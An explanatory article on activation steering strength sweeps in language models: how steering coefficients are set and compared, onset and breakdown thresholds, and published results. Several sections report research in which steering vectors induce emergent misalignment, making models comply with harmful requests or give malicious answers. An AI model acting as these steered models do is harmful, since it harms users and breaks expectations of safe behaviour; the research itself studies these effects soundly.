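# Threshold behaviour in activation steering strength sweeps

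## Steering vectors, coefficients and strength sweeps

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token position it computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, which it uses to predict the next token. To steer the model, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations at some layer and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. A suitable vector makes the model's answers to the same prompt more cheerful, more flattering or more malicious. Steering is a way to study a model as well as control it. If adding a direction brings out a behaviour, that is some evidence that the direction plays a causal part in the behaviour.

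Researchers must choose how far to push a model's activations as well as where to push them, and they know less about how far. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how too small a push fails to produce the intended behaviour, while too large a push makes the model's performance collapse. Researchers usually look for the usable range by trial, raising the strength in steps and reading the model's output.

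### The residual stream and the steering rule

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block moves information between token positions and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, information stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. This is why steering works, since a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 30.

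The rule itself is one line:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the residual stream at one token position, **v** is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, which multiplies **v** and so sets how far the activation moves. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add the same vector at every position of the prompt, while others add it only at the last token.

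In most of these models, each block first rescales its input vector to a standard size, so it responds mainly to the direction of **h** + α**v**. This direction depends on the size of α**v** relative to **h**. The length of the sum still affects later layers, because adding their outputs to a longer vector changes its direction less.

The most common way to obtain **v** is to take a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on texts that show a concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared 500 generated responses that expressed a trait such as "evil" or "joy" with either 500 that expressed its opposite or 500 that the model produced from an empty prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 256 pairs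 of contrasting completions and then scaled the difference to length 1. Such a vector is called a concept direction, a direction in activation space that researchers think represents a concept. It may also represent other things, since the two sets of texts can differ in more than one way.

A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active components out of a very large stock. Each component, or latent, has its own direction. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active at any token. One latent responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers added its direction to the activations of the ordinary GPT-4o, the model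 began to give malicious answers. Some researchers instead "clamp" a latent, forcing its activation to a set value. The size of the change then depends on how active the latent already was, so a clamped value is not a coefficient α in the sense of the rule above.

A researcher can also find **v** by optimisation, freezing the model's weights and using gradient descent to adjust only the vector until the model gives high probability to example texts that show the behaviour. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network that computes the displacement from the current activation and a description of a trait. The strength setting is a "flow time", the length of time for which the activation follows the learned field, and doubling it need not double the displacement.

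### What a sweep holds fixed and what it scores

A strength sweep is a series of runs with the same vector, layer and prompts in which only the coefficient changes. A careful sweep also keeps the token positions, sampling temperature and maximum answer length constant. Sampled text varies from run to run, so each coefficient needs many answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues drew 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and Jin and colleagues drew ten responses to each of 20 questions.

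The most direct score is the probability of particular next tokens. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) steers toward a concept such as Paris on neutral prompts and records how the log-probability of Paris-related tokens changes relative to that of Tokyo-related tokens. This needs no sampling and detects changes too small to show up in generated text.

Most behaviours cannot be measured from a few tokens, so researchers use a second language model as a judge. In Jin and colleagues' study, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Wang and colleagues' judge grades answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the researchers count grades 4 and 5 as misaligned. This difference matters when looking for thresholds, because counting answers above a cut-off builds a threshold into the measurement.

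A separate rating covers coherence. In Wang and colleagues' rubric, an answer is incoherent if a significant part of it is scrambled words, nonsensical repetition or phrases that do not fit together; one or two slips do not count. Cross-entropy is an alternative that needs no judge. It measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed it on a million tokens of web pages.

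### Onset, breakdown and the working window

Two numbers summarise such a sweep. The onset threshold is the coefficient at which the target behaviour first appears at a stated rate. The breakdown threshold is the coefficient at which coherence falls below a stated level. With *s*(α) for the behaviour score, *c*(α) for mean coherence, and *r* and τ for the two stated levels,

$$\alpha_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\alpha \ge 0 : s(\alpha) \ge r\}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{breakdown}} = \min\{\alpha \ge 0 : c(\alpha) < \tau\}.$$

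The working window is the range of coefficients between them.

Studies seldom use these names, but several compute the same quantities. Jin and colleagues fit a never-decreasing curve to the trait scores and take the smallest strength at which the curve reaches a requested score. This strength is an onset threshold. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds the coefficient for a target coherence by binary search between 0 and 10, stopping once the interval is narrower than 0.01. The search gives a unique answer only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. Wang and colleagues tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and, for each latent, kept the highest strength at which no more than 10 percent of answers were incoherent.

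A steering vector may have no usable range of strengths. Jin and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on Qwen3-8B, requiring mean coherence to stay at 75 or above. The sycophancy vector reached a trait score of 89.9 out of 100, while the "evil" vector reached 3.3. With the onset level set at a trait score of 50, only the sycophancy vector has a usable range.

The thresholds also depend on the prompts. Jin and colleagues chose strengths for their trained controller that met the coherence floor on ten questions, then tested them on ten others. On the new questions, the strengths still met the floor for one of three traits on a Llama model, two on Qwen and all three on Gemma.

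These definitions don't require a jump. A straight line that rises from 0 to 100 has an onset threshold where it crosses 50, at *r* = 50. When the behaviour seems to appear suddenly after several steps with little effect, the onset might mark a boundary between concepts inside the network. This would be the case if activations sat on plateaus, regions where a small move barely changes the output, with narrow transition zones at their edges. A more ordinary explanation is that the probability of the behaviour rises smoothly all along and becomes visible only once it is large enough to affect sampled text. Another is that the push disrupts the computation, and part of what the judge counts as the target behaviour is an early stage of that disruption.

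The last possibility involves off-distribution activations, which are unlike those the network produces on ordinary text. The later layers were trained only on ordinary activations, so they may not behave sensibly on others. An activation can be off-distribution because it is too long. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that reads text and images, the residual stream had an average length between 244 and 391 at the steered layers, while the mean-difference vectors for emotions had lengths of only 33 to 59. The study warns that a push as long as the residual stream, about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, would produce degenerate text.

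An activation of normal length can be off-distribution too. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) fed random vectors of standard size into the feed-forward blocks of GPT2-XL, and about four times as many hidden units switched on as with real activations.

### Why raw coefficients do not compare

Published sweeps use very different coefficient ranges. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) varies the coefficient from −5 to 5, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) from 1 to 20, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues go up to 200. These values can't be compared directly across studies. Jin and colleagues write that a coefficient's value "has no intrinsic behavioral meaning". It also has no fixed geometric meaning, because the length of the added vector is α times the length of **v**, and its effect depends on the length of **h**.

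Some researchers scale **v** to length 1, and others leave it as the subtraction produced it. The length of the residual stream also varies between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports averages of about 1577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) needed coefficients of 8 to 14 on Llama and 200 to 1200 on Gemma, and attributes the gap mainly to how the two sets of SAE directions were scaled. That explanation seems inconsistent with the paper's formula, which divides each direction by its length, so that the coefficient equals the length of the push. A difference in residual-stream size seems the likelier cause.

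The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth. In GPT2-XL, Heimersheim and Turner found that it grew by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. A fixed coefficient therefore has a weaker effect at later layers, unless the researcher scales the steering vector to match. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) did scale it, multiplying each coefficient by the activation norm at the target layer. In a model with two billion parameters, that norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, so the same grid of coefficients steered about 2.5 times more strongly at layer 24, and coherence collapsed. The scaling convention alone can thus account for part of a difference in threshold between two layers.

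### Three units of strength

Researchers can state strength as α itself, as the size of α**v** relative to **h**, or as the angle through which **h** turns. Raw α is enough within one sweep, where nothing else changes. The relative size is

$$\eta = \frac{\|\alpha \mathbf{v}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|},$$

and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a version of it beside α, so that readers can compare operating points across layers and model families. The angle θ follows from the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. If **v** is perpendicular to **h**, the formulas are short:

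$$\tan\theta = \eta, \qquad \|\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}\| = \|\mathbf{h}\|\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}.$$

Suppose **h** has length 100, and **v** has length 10 and is perpendicular to **h**. At α = 5 the push has length 50, so the activation turns 26.6 degrees and its length becomes 111.8.

| α | Relative size η | Turn of **h** | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 100.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 26.6° | 111.8 |
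| 10 | 1 | 45.0° | 141.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 63.4° | 223.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 78.7° | 509.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 84.3° | 1005.0 |

When **v** is perpendicular to **h**, the angle stays below 90 degrees, while the length grows without limit. Increasing α mostly turns the activation at first, but later mostly lengthens it. Going from α = 50 to α = 100 adds less than six degrees and nearly doubles the length. Equal increases in α therefore produce unequal changes in angle, and a curve that bends sharply when plotted against one may bend less when plotted against the other. If **v** is not perpendicular to **h**, the limit is the angle between the two vectors.

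Applied to published sweeps, the conversion brings very different numbers close together. The angles below assume a perpendicular **v**.

| Sweep | Upper end as reported | Relative size | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering grids*, Qwen | 1000 | 0.63 | 32.4° |
| *Steering grids*, Gemma | 400 | 0.52 | 27.4° |
| *Steering grids*, Llama | 10 | 0.29 | 15.9° |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.75 | 36.9° |

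Relative size depends on which activation length is used as the denominator. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) divides by the average length at the layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by the length of each token's own activation. The choice can matter a good deal. In the Qwen model of *Steering grids*, activation length averaged 1577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text. A push of 1000 should lengthen a typical prompt activation by a factor of 1.18, but the measured factor during generation was 1.57. A fixed coefficient therefore produces different relative strengths at different tokens, and as Aparin and Gaintseva point out, the same α turns different tokens by different amounts. In the worked example, α = 5 would turn a token of length 50 by 45 degrees and a token of length 100 by 26.6 degrees.

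Rotation avoids the stretching. *Angular Steering* (2025) picks a two-dimensional plane and turns the part of the activation that lies in it, leaving everything else alone. *Selective Steering* (2026), which builds on that method, uses the ordinary formula for turning a point in a plane through an angle θ. A point with coordinates (*x*, *y*) moves to

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\;\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta).$$

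The length stays constant at any angle, and the angle can exceed 90 or even 180 degrees. Such a method has no α to convert, so its sweeps run over degrees. In the worked example, rotating **h** by 45 degrees toward **v** gives a vector with the same direction as the addition at α = 10, but with length 100 instead of 141.4. Aparin and Gaintseva use such pairs to study the effects of the turn and the added length on the text separately. An additive sweep alone cannot separate these effects, since every increase in α changes both the direction and the length.

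## What strength sweeps show: little effect, target behaviour, incoherence

As researchers raise the steering coefficient, a model's answers often change little at first, then show the target behaviour, then become incoherent. Published sweeps differ in how sharp these transitions are, and in some models the target behaviour never appears.

### All three stages in one sweep

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested five steering strengths on the 64-layer model Qwen3.5-27B to find out whether steering can cause emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that some models show after training on a narrow harmful task. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer. They then added these averages, multiplied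 by α, to the original model at layers 0 to 15 and gave it 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. An answer met the target criterion if judge models gave it a harmfulness score above zero and a coherence score above 50 out of 100.

| α | Answers meeting the target criterion | Share of 313 | Answers passing the coherence bar | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32% | 313 (100%) | 94.05 |
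| 2 | 27 | 8.63% | – | – |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.38% | – | – |
| 3 | 40 | 12.78% | 63 (20.13%) | 26.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 4 (1.28%) | 4.30 |

(Cao and colleagues plot the coherence figures for α = 2 and 2.5 without printing the numbers.)

Most of the rise comes between α = 2 and α = 2.5. Five points are too few to show the shape of the curve, and the rise looks less sudden in log-odds. On that scale, the rate climbs by about 3.4 per unit of α between 1 and 2 and by about 3.7 per unit between 2 and 2.5, which is roughly the steady climb that a smooth S-shaped probability curve would give. The 3.4 figure is rough because it depends on a single answer at α = 1. Cao and colleagues write that their observations do not establish a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change of state at a critical value.

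The count of qualifying answers falls after α = 2.5 because answers lose coherence. At α = 3, four in five answers failed the coherence bar, yet 40 of the 63 that passed it, or 63 percent, still met the target criterion. The failures were severe. One answer at α = 3 opened by repeating a formatting marker four times, and one at α = 5 opened with little more than markers that end a text. The peak in the middle results from counting only answers that are both harmful and coherent. As coherence approaches zero, the count must too, whatever has happened to the behaviour.

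### What researchers do with incoherent answers

In their sweep of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues instead drew a new sample whenever an answer was incoherent, so their misalignment score covers only coherent answers. By that method, Cao and colleagues' result at α = 3 would be about 63 percent instead of 12.78 percent, and the drop after α = 2.5 might disappear. The same set of answers could therefore produce a curve that rises and then falls or one that rises steadily, depending on how a study handles incoherent answers.

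In the first round of the GPT-4o sweep, Wang and colleagues steered with each of the 1,000 SAE latents whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, using a strength of 0.4. They state strength as a multiple of the typical activation length at that layer, so 0.4 turns an activation by about 22 degrees if the latent's direction is perpendicular to it. In their experience, this strength was a good compromise between visible behaviour and coherent text. In the second round, they ran the 40 latents that produced the most misaligned answers through the sweep from 0.05 to 0.75, with its cap of 10 percent incoherent answers, and kept ten for the final list.

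Their published curves stop at the 10 percent cap, so they show the behaviour growing but not the collapse. The first round also kept only latents that work at a strength of 0.4. A latent that needs 0.5 before it has any effect would have scored near zero and dropped out, so the second round can't be used to estimate how common a usable range of strengths is among latents in general.

### Finding a threshold when answers are noisy

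In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) needed a threshold for each latent. They gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations of everyday and academic subjects, while steering the models toward an unrelated topic. For example, a model might have to explain how to organise a closet while a latent for culinary terms pushed it toward food. In their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, they added the latent's direction at layer 33 of 80 for every generated token. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic.

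Without steering, the five models' average scores ranged from 87.8 to 91.8. Weak steering barely changed the answers, while strong steering produced repetition or nonsense that scored close to zero. McKenzie and colleagues define a latent's threshold as the coefficient at which the average score falls to 30. A fluent answer about cooking and gibberish both score low, so the answers at that coefficient may include both kinds of failure. This threshold therefore matches neither the onset threshold nor the breakdown threshold defined above.

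Individual scores are bimodal and rarely fall near 30, because most answers either stay largely on topic or derail completely. If good answers score 90 and derailed ones score 0, an average of 30 means that one answer in three is good. Raising the coefficient changes the proportion of good answers, so the average can change gradually even though each answer seems to switch abruptly from good to derailed.

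Feedback through the text could produce such a split without any sharp boundary in the activations. Each word a language model writes depends on the words it has already written, so a few words about cooking make more cooking likely. McKenzie and colleagues have some evidence for this. In 447 cases, they compared steered text with and without an on-topic passage before it. With the same steering, the average relevance score was 8.7 without the passage and 30.4 with it.

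Bimodal scores also make a threshold hard to locate. The binary search in *Steer Like the LLM* tests the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that appears to contain the target. If one batch of answers scores too high or too low, the search discards the half that contains the threshold and cannot return to it.

McKenzie and colleagues instead use probabilistic bisection, a method that Waeber, Frazier and Henderson analysed in 2013. The search keeps a probability distribution over where the threshold might be. Each test takes place at the median *m* of that distribution, the point with half the probability on either side. The result then shifts probability toward one side without ruling out the other. If the score is still above 30, the threshold probably lies at a higher coefficient, and the density *f* changes to

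$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} 2p\,f(x) & \text{if } x > m \\ 2(1-p)\,f(x) & \text{if } x < m \end{cases}$$

where *p* is the assumed chance that a test points the right way, and must exceed one half. If the score is below 30, the two factors change places.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and *p* is 0.7. The first test is at 5. A score above 30 raises the probability that the threshold is above 5 from 50 to 70 percent and moves the median to about 6.4. If a test at 6.4 then scores below 30, the median moves back to about 5.4. Later results can correct a misleading one, though this takes a few extra tests.

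The scores still need averaging within each test. In the example with scores of 90 and 0, two thirds of single answers fall below 30 at the true threshold. A search that compared single answers with 30 would settle at the strength where half the answers derail and the average score is 45.

Thresholds differed so much between latents that McKenzie and colleagues calibrated each one separately. If a researcher skips this step and averages results across many latents at each coefficient, the curve will look gradual even if every latent has a sharp transition, because the transitions occur at different coefficients. A researcher could also make the opposite error of seeing a steep curve for one latent and assuming that others will have one too.

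### Self-correction at intermediate strengths

Near the threshold, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stops in the middle of an answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and starts again on the proper topic while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. With each latent at its own threshold, 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers contained an explicit restart, and 3.8 percent contained one that improved the score. In the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, fewer than 1 percent of answers improved this way. None of the 7,892 trials without steering contained a restart.

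They also ran a sweep that used the same ten coefficients for every latent, spread on both sides of the typical threshold. Restarts were most frequent slightly below that threshold and rarer in both directions. This makes sense, since weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a correction. The evidence is thin, however, because even at the peak only 2.7 percent of about 226 answers, or roughly six, contained restarts.

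Restarts can raise the apparent onset threshold if a researcher scores only the last version of each answer. An answer that begins with recipes and then returns to closets counts as unaffected, so reaching the stated rate of affected answers takes stronger steering. McKenzie and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on the first attempt alone.

In an ordinary sweep, the distortion from explicit restarts should be small, at most about four percentage points in the researchers' main model. It can be larger if the prompt encourages self-monitoring. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track after going off topic, 31.7 percent of answers contained a restart and 14.8 percent improved, while first-attempt scores stayed about the same. Such an instruction could therefore shift a threshold measured on final answers but barely change one measured on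 first attempts.

The model doesn't need to detect the tampering with its activations to restart an answer, because reading the off-topic text is enough. In a further experiment, McKenzie and colleagues took off-topic openings from steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts succeeded. Steering lowered both figures, to 2 to 3 percent and about 50 percent.

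The text after a restart is harder to explain. Steered text scored 54.5 after a natural correction, compared with 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length. Ordinary context thus accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

### Does the window narrow in larger models?

An informal online post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the working window shrinks as models become more capable and may eventually close. Its author had Claude, Anthropic's language model, run sweeps on Google's Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, a kind of falcon. The test question was what type of bird a caracara is. At each strength, the author recorded the proportion of answers containing "owl" and the model's score on five simple Python questions.

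The post defines the viable window as the range where the model gives the wrong answer but can still write code. This is like the working window, but with coding in place of coherence. Small models had a viable window, but larger ones had none because they became incoherent before they began to answer "owl". The author tested only the three smaller models on two further questions, about geography and planets, and the window again shrank with model size.

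Both curves for a model use the same coefficient, so their order doesn't depend on the vector's length or the size of the model's activations. That makes the missing window more informative than a comparison of raw coefficients would be. Other parts of the design are weak. The vector comes from one pair of words in one sentence, and counting "owl" cannot distinguish a wrong answer from babble about owls. The word pairs also differ across questions. For the bird question, both words were wrong answers, while for the other two, one word was the correct answer.

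The author suspects that steering toward a specific false fact is unusually hard, and that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers. One commenter suggested another explanation: larger models have more complex representations, so pushing their activations in a straight line takes them out of the normal range. Another commenter, who steers by changing the model's weights, reported no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

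Results from other models are mixed. McKenzie and colleagues found the most self-correction in their largest model, which fits the post's argument that capable models recover from weak pushes. But Cao and colleagues found that the target rate rose with size within the Qwen3.5 family, from 18.21 percent at 4 billion parameters to 19.81 percent at 9 billion and 23.32 percent at 27 billion. They compared the models at a single strength and chose layers separately for each, so their figures show that steering still worked in the largest model but don't measure how wide its window was. It remains a conjecture that the window narrows generally, and the only direct evidence is one small experiment.

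### Dense sweeps and tipping points

A finer grid of strengths should show a transition more clearly. *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that by default tests 41 strengths, from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and applies it to the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. Each prompt offers a supportive reply labelled A and an unsupportive reply labelled B, and stops just before the choice. The steering vector is the difference of means between prompts that end in A and prompts that end in B.

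The main measure is the difference between the logits of A and B. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the log-odds between the tokens. Ismail and colleagues also calculate this difference from the activations at intermediate layers to follow the effect through the network.

One paper reports tipping points, where a small push flips the model's preference. In its main example, adding the vector at layer 3 makes the logit difference at layer 6 rise with α, and the preference flips where that difference crosses zero, near α = 0. This differs from an onset after a flat stretch. It shows that the unsteered model had almost no preference between A and B, so a slight push in either direction could determine which one it favoured. A logit difference that rose linearly with α and passed through zero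 would produce the same flip.

Ismail and colleagues also plot each token's rank among all possible next tokens. Ranks change in whole steps, so this plot can show a flip even when the underlying scores move gradually. They treat it only as a coarse indicator.

The effect also depends on the layer at which it is measured. With the vector added at layer 0, the logit difference rises steeply at layer 1 but only slightly at layer 11, the last layer, whose output determines the next token. A flip at an intermediate layer may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

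A random vector and a vector perpendicular to the steering vector both gave flat curves, which suggests that the effect is specific to the chosen direction. But the random vector had length 1, while the steering vector was an unscaled difference of means, so the random vector may have had no visible effect because it was shorter. A random vector of the same length as the steering vector would settle this. The sweep also measures only the next token, so it cannot show whether longer text becomes incoherent.

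### What moves the thresholds

The choice of vector matters even within one model. Cao and colleagues built a second set of vectors from a copy of Qwen3.5-27B that they had fine-tuned on secure code. At α = 3 and layers 22 to 25, these vectors produced no target answers on the 313 prompts, and every answer passed the coherence bar. The insecure-code vectors produced 23.32 percent target answers in the same setting. The researchers did not rescale the vectors, so the two sets may differ in length as well as direction.

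*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using difference-of-means vectors added at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. Most traits peaked at low or moderate coefficients and then declined, but a minority, mainly style and formatting traits, kept rising with stronger steering. Imitations of public figures lost quality early.

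A vector's separation score, based on how differently its positive and negative examples expressed the trait, did not predict how well it steered (correlation −0.045). The number of examples did matter. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets peaked at lower coefficients, while vectors from larger ones kept improving and broke down at higher coefficients. This may be because averaging over more examples removes irrelevant components, so less of the steering goes into directions that only do damage. The owl vector, with one example of each word, has the disadvantage of a small dataset.

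The choice of layers also matters. In Cao and colleagues' layer comparison at α = 3, the target rate was 33.55 percent when steering at layers 22 to 25 and 0.32 percent at layers 24 and 25 alone. Part of that gap may come from steering at two layers instead of four. The 33.55 percent is also ten points above the rate in their main comparison, which used the same layers and strength, so differences of that size may be unreliable.

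Opposite directions along one vector can have different thresholds. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* tested a vector between calm and stormy prose at eight relative strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5, at each of 28 layers. It was easy to move a calm passage toward storm and harder to move a stormy one toward calm.

The best strength also varies from one activation to the next. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, steered models from English toward Chinese and set the strength separately for each activation. This produced 4 percent more Chinese tokens and 19 percent fewer non-Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did. A fixed strength is evidently too weak for some activations or too strong for others, and a sweep that reports only averages does not show this.

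The breakdown threshold depends heavily on what the researcher counts as breakdown. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) found that the largest push that kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a multiplication task within five points was 1 percent of the residual stream's length. Wang and colleagues considered a push 40 times larger, in relative terms, a reasonable starting point for fluent text from GPT-4o. The models and vectors differ, but arithmetic may well fail long before grammar does. Sampling settings can also shift the threshold. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Repetition is a common symptom of breakdown, so the penalty probably makes text look coherent at strengths where it otherwise would not.

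### Missing windows and gradual onsets

Like Gemma 3, one model in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) had no middle stage. The paper steers models to change how readily they act, while trying to preserve their ability to tell when action is appropriate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, no strength on the grid kept that ability within the required range. The text may have stayed fluent, but the middle stage was missing because the study required more than fluency.

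A grid can also miss a stage. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B at coefficients from 15 to 45. Results were near chance at the low end and showed no degradation at 45, so any breakdown threshold lies above the range tested. In Bas and Novak's sweep, which started at 1, trait expression was already rising and coherence already falling at the smallest coefficients, so the sweep cannot show whether there is a flat first stage below 1.

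In another sweep, the change was gradual even from zero. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B at six strengths from 0 to 0.5 and measured accuracy on common-sense and arithmetic questions. Accuracy improved smoothly on both tasks and began to decline at the top of the range.

Some behaviours have no onset because the unsteered model already shows them. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studies how often a model switches from one cluster of related words to another. Gemma-9B did so at a rate of 0.29 without steering. Steering in one direction at layer 26 raised the rate to 0.70, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.07. A small increase in log-odds is easy to detect when a behaviour starts at 29 percent, but may add only a few answers in a thousand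 when it starts near zero, as in Cao and colleagues' sweep.

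## How a smooth change in probability can look like a threshold

A behaviour can seem to appear suddenly even though its probability has been rising since the first step of the sweep. Suppose a model must choose between a target answer and one alternative. The log-odds of the target are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Suppose they follow a straight line:

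$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -6 + 2\alpha$$

Each unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The log-odds rise at the same rate at every strength, but the answers seem to switch on around α = 3.

| α | Log-odds | Probability of target | Most probable answer | Chance that 20 samples contain no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | alternative | 95% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | alternative | 70% |
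| 2 | −2 | 12% | alternative | 8% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | tie | almost 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | target | almost 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | target | almost 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a researcher who uses it here sees no effect below α = 3 and a complete one above. Random sampling makes the change look more gradual, but the start of the rise is still easy to miss. At α = 1, the odds of the target answer are already more than seven times their original value, yet about seven in ten batches of 20 answers would contain no target answer.

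For any straight line *b* + *a*α, the onset threshold at a stated rate *r* is

$$\alpha_{\text{onset}} = \frac{\log\frac{r}{1-r} - b}{a}.$$

In the example, this gives an α of 1.9 for a rate of 10 percent and 3 for a rate of 50 percent. The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/*a* units of α, and the midpoint is at −*b*/*a*. The climb divided by the distance from zero to the midpoint is therefore 4.4/|*b*|, which depends only on how rare the behaviour was before steering. This ratio is 73 percent when *b* = −6 and 22 percent when *b* = −20, which corresponds to a starting probability of about two in a billion. On a plot that begins at zero, rarer behaviours therefore seem to switch on more abruptly, whatever the slope *a*.

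### A model with no plateau in it

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive S-shaped curves from a model simple enough to solve on paper. Its vocabulary consists of separate groups of tokens, each standing for one concept, such as lower-case letters, upper-case letters and Greek letters in their example. Every context contains tokens from a single group, such as "aab", and each token is more likely after a context from its own group than after one from another group. Only the context's group affects these probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real text mixes concepts and an abstract concept rarely matches a fixed list of tokens.

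The network is just as bare. It stores a separate vector **h** for each context and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to produce the logits, with no layers in between. The researchers assume perfect training, so the network's probabilities match those in the data. If **v** is a difference of means, the steered logits are

$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}.$$

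Each logit therefore changes at a constant rate as α rises. Apart from a constant that all tokens share, and that has no effect on the probabilities, the rate for a token *z* is

$$M(z) = \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over concept contexts} - \text{average of } \log p(z) \text{ over comparison contexts}.$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call *M*(*z*) the token's log-odds, but it compares two sets of contexts, not two outcomes as in the opening example. Under their assumptions, *M* is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. Steering multiplies each token's original probability by *e* raised to the power α*M*(*z*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

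Their first theorem concerns single tokens. The probability of a token changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\left(M(z) - \bar{M}(\alpha)\right),$$

where the average $\bar{M}(\alpha)$ weights each token's *M* by its current probability. Steering moves probability toward tokens with high *M*, so this average keeps rising. A token gains probability while its own *M* exceeds the average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. Most tokens thus rise to a single peak and then fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest *M*, which always rise, and those with the lowest, which always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The position of each peak also depends on the context, which gives a theoretical reason for setting α separately for each prompt.

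Suppose, for example, that the target concept is joy and has two tokens. "Happy" starts with odds of 1 in 100 against the rest of the vocabulary and has an *M* of 0.5, while "ecstatic" starts with odds of 1 in 100,000 and has an *M* of 3. All other tokens have an *M* of zero.

| α | "Happy" | "Ecstatic" | Either | Log-odds of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.001% | 0.99% | −4.6 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 1.6% | −4.1 |
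| 2 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 3.0% | −3.5 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 11% | −2.1 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 60% | 63% | 0.5 |
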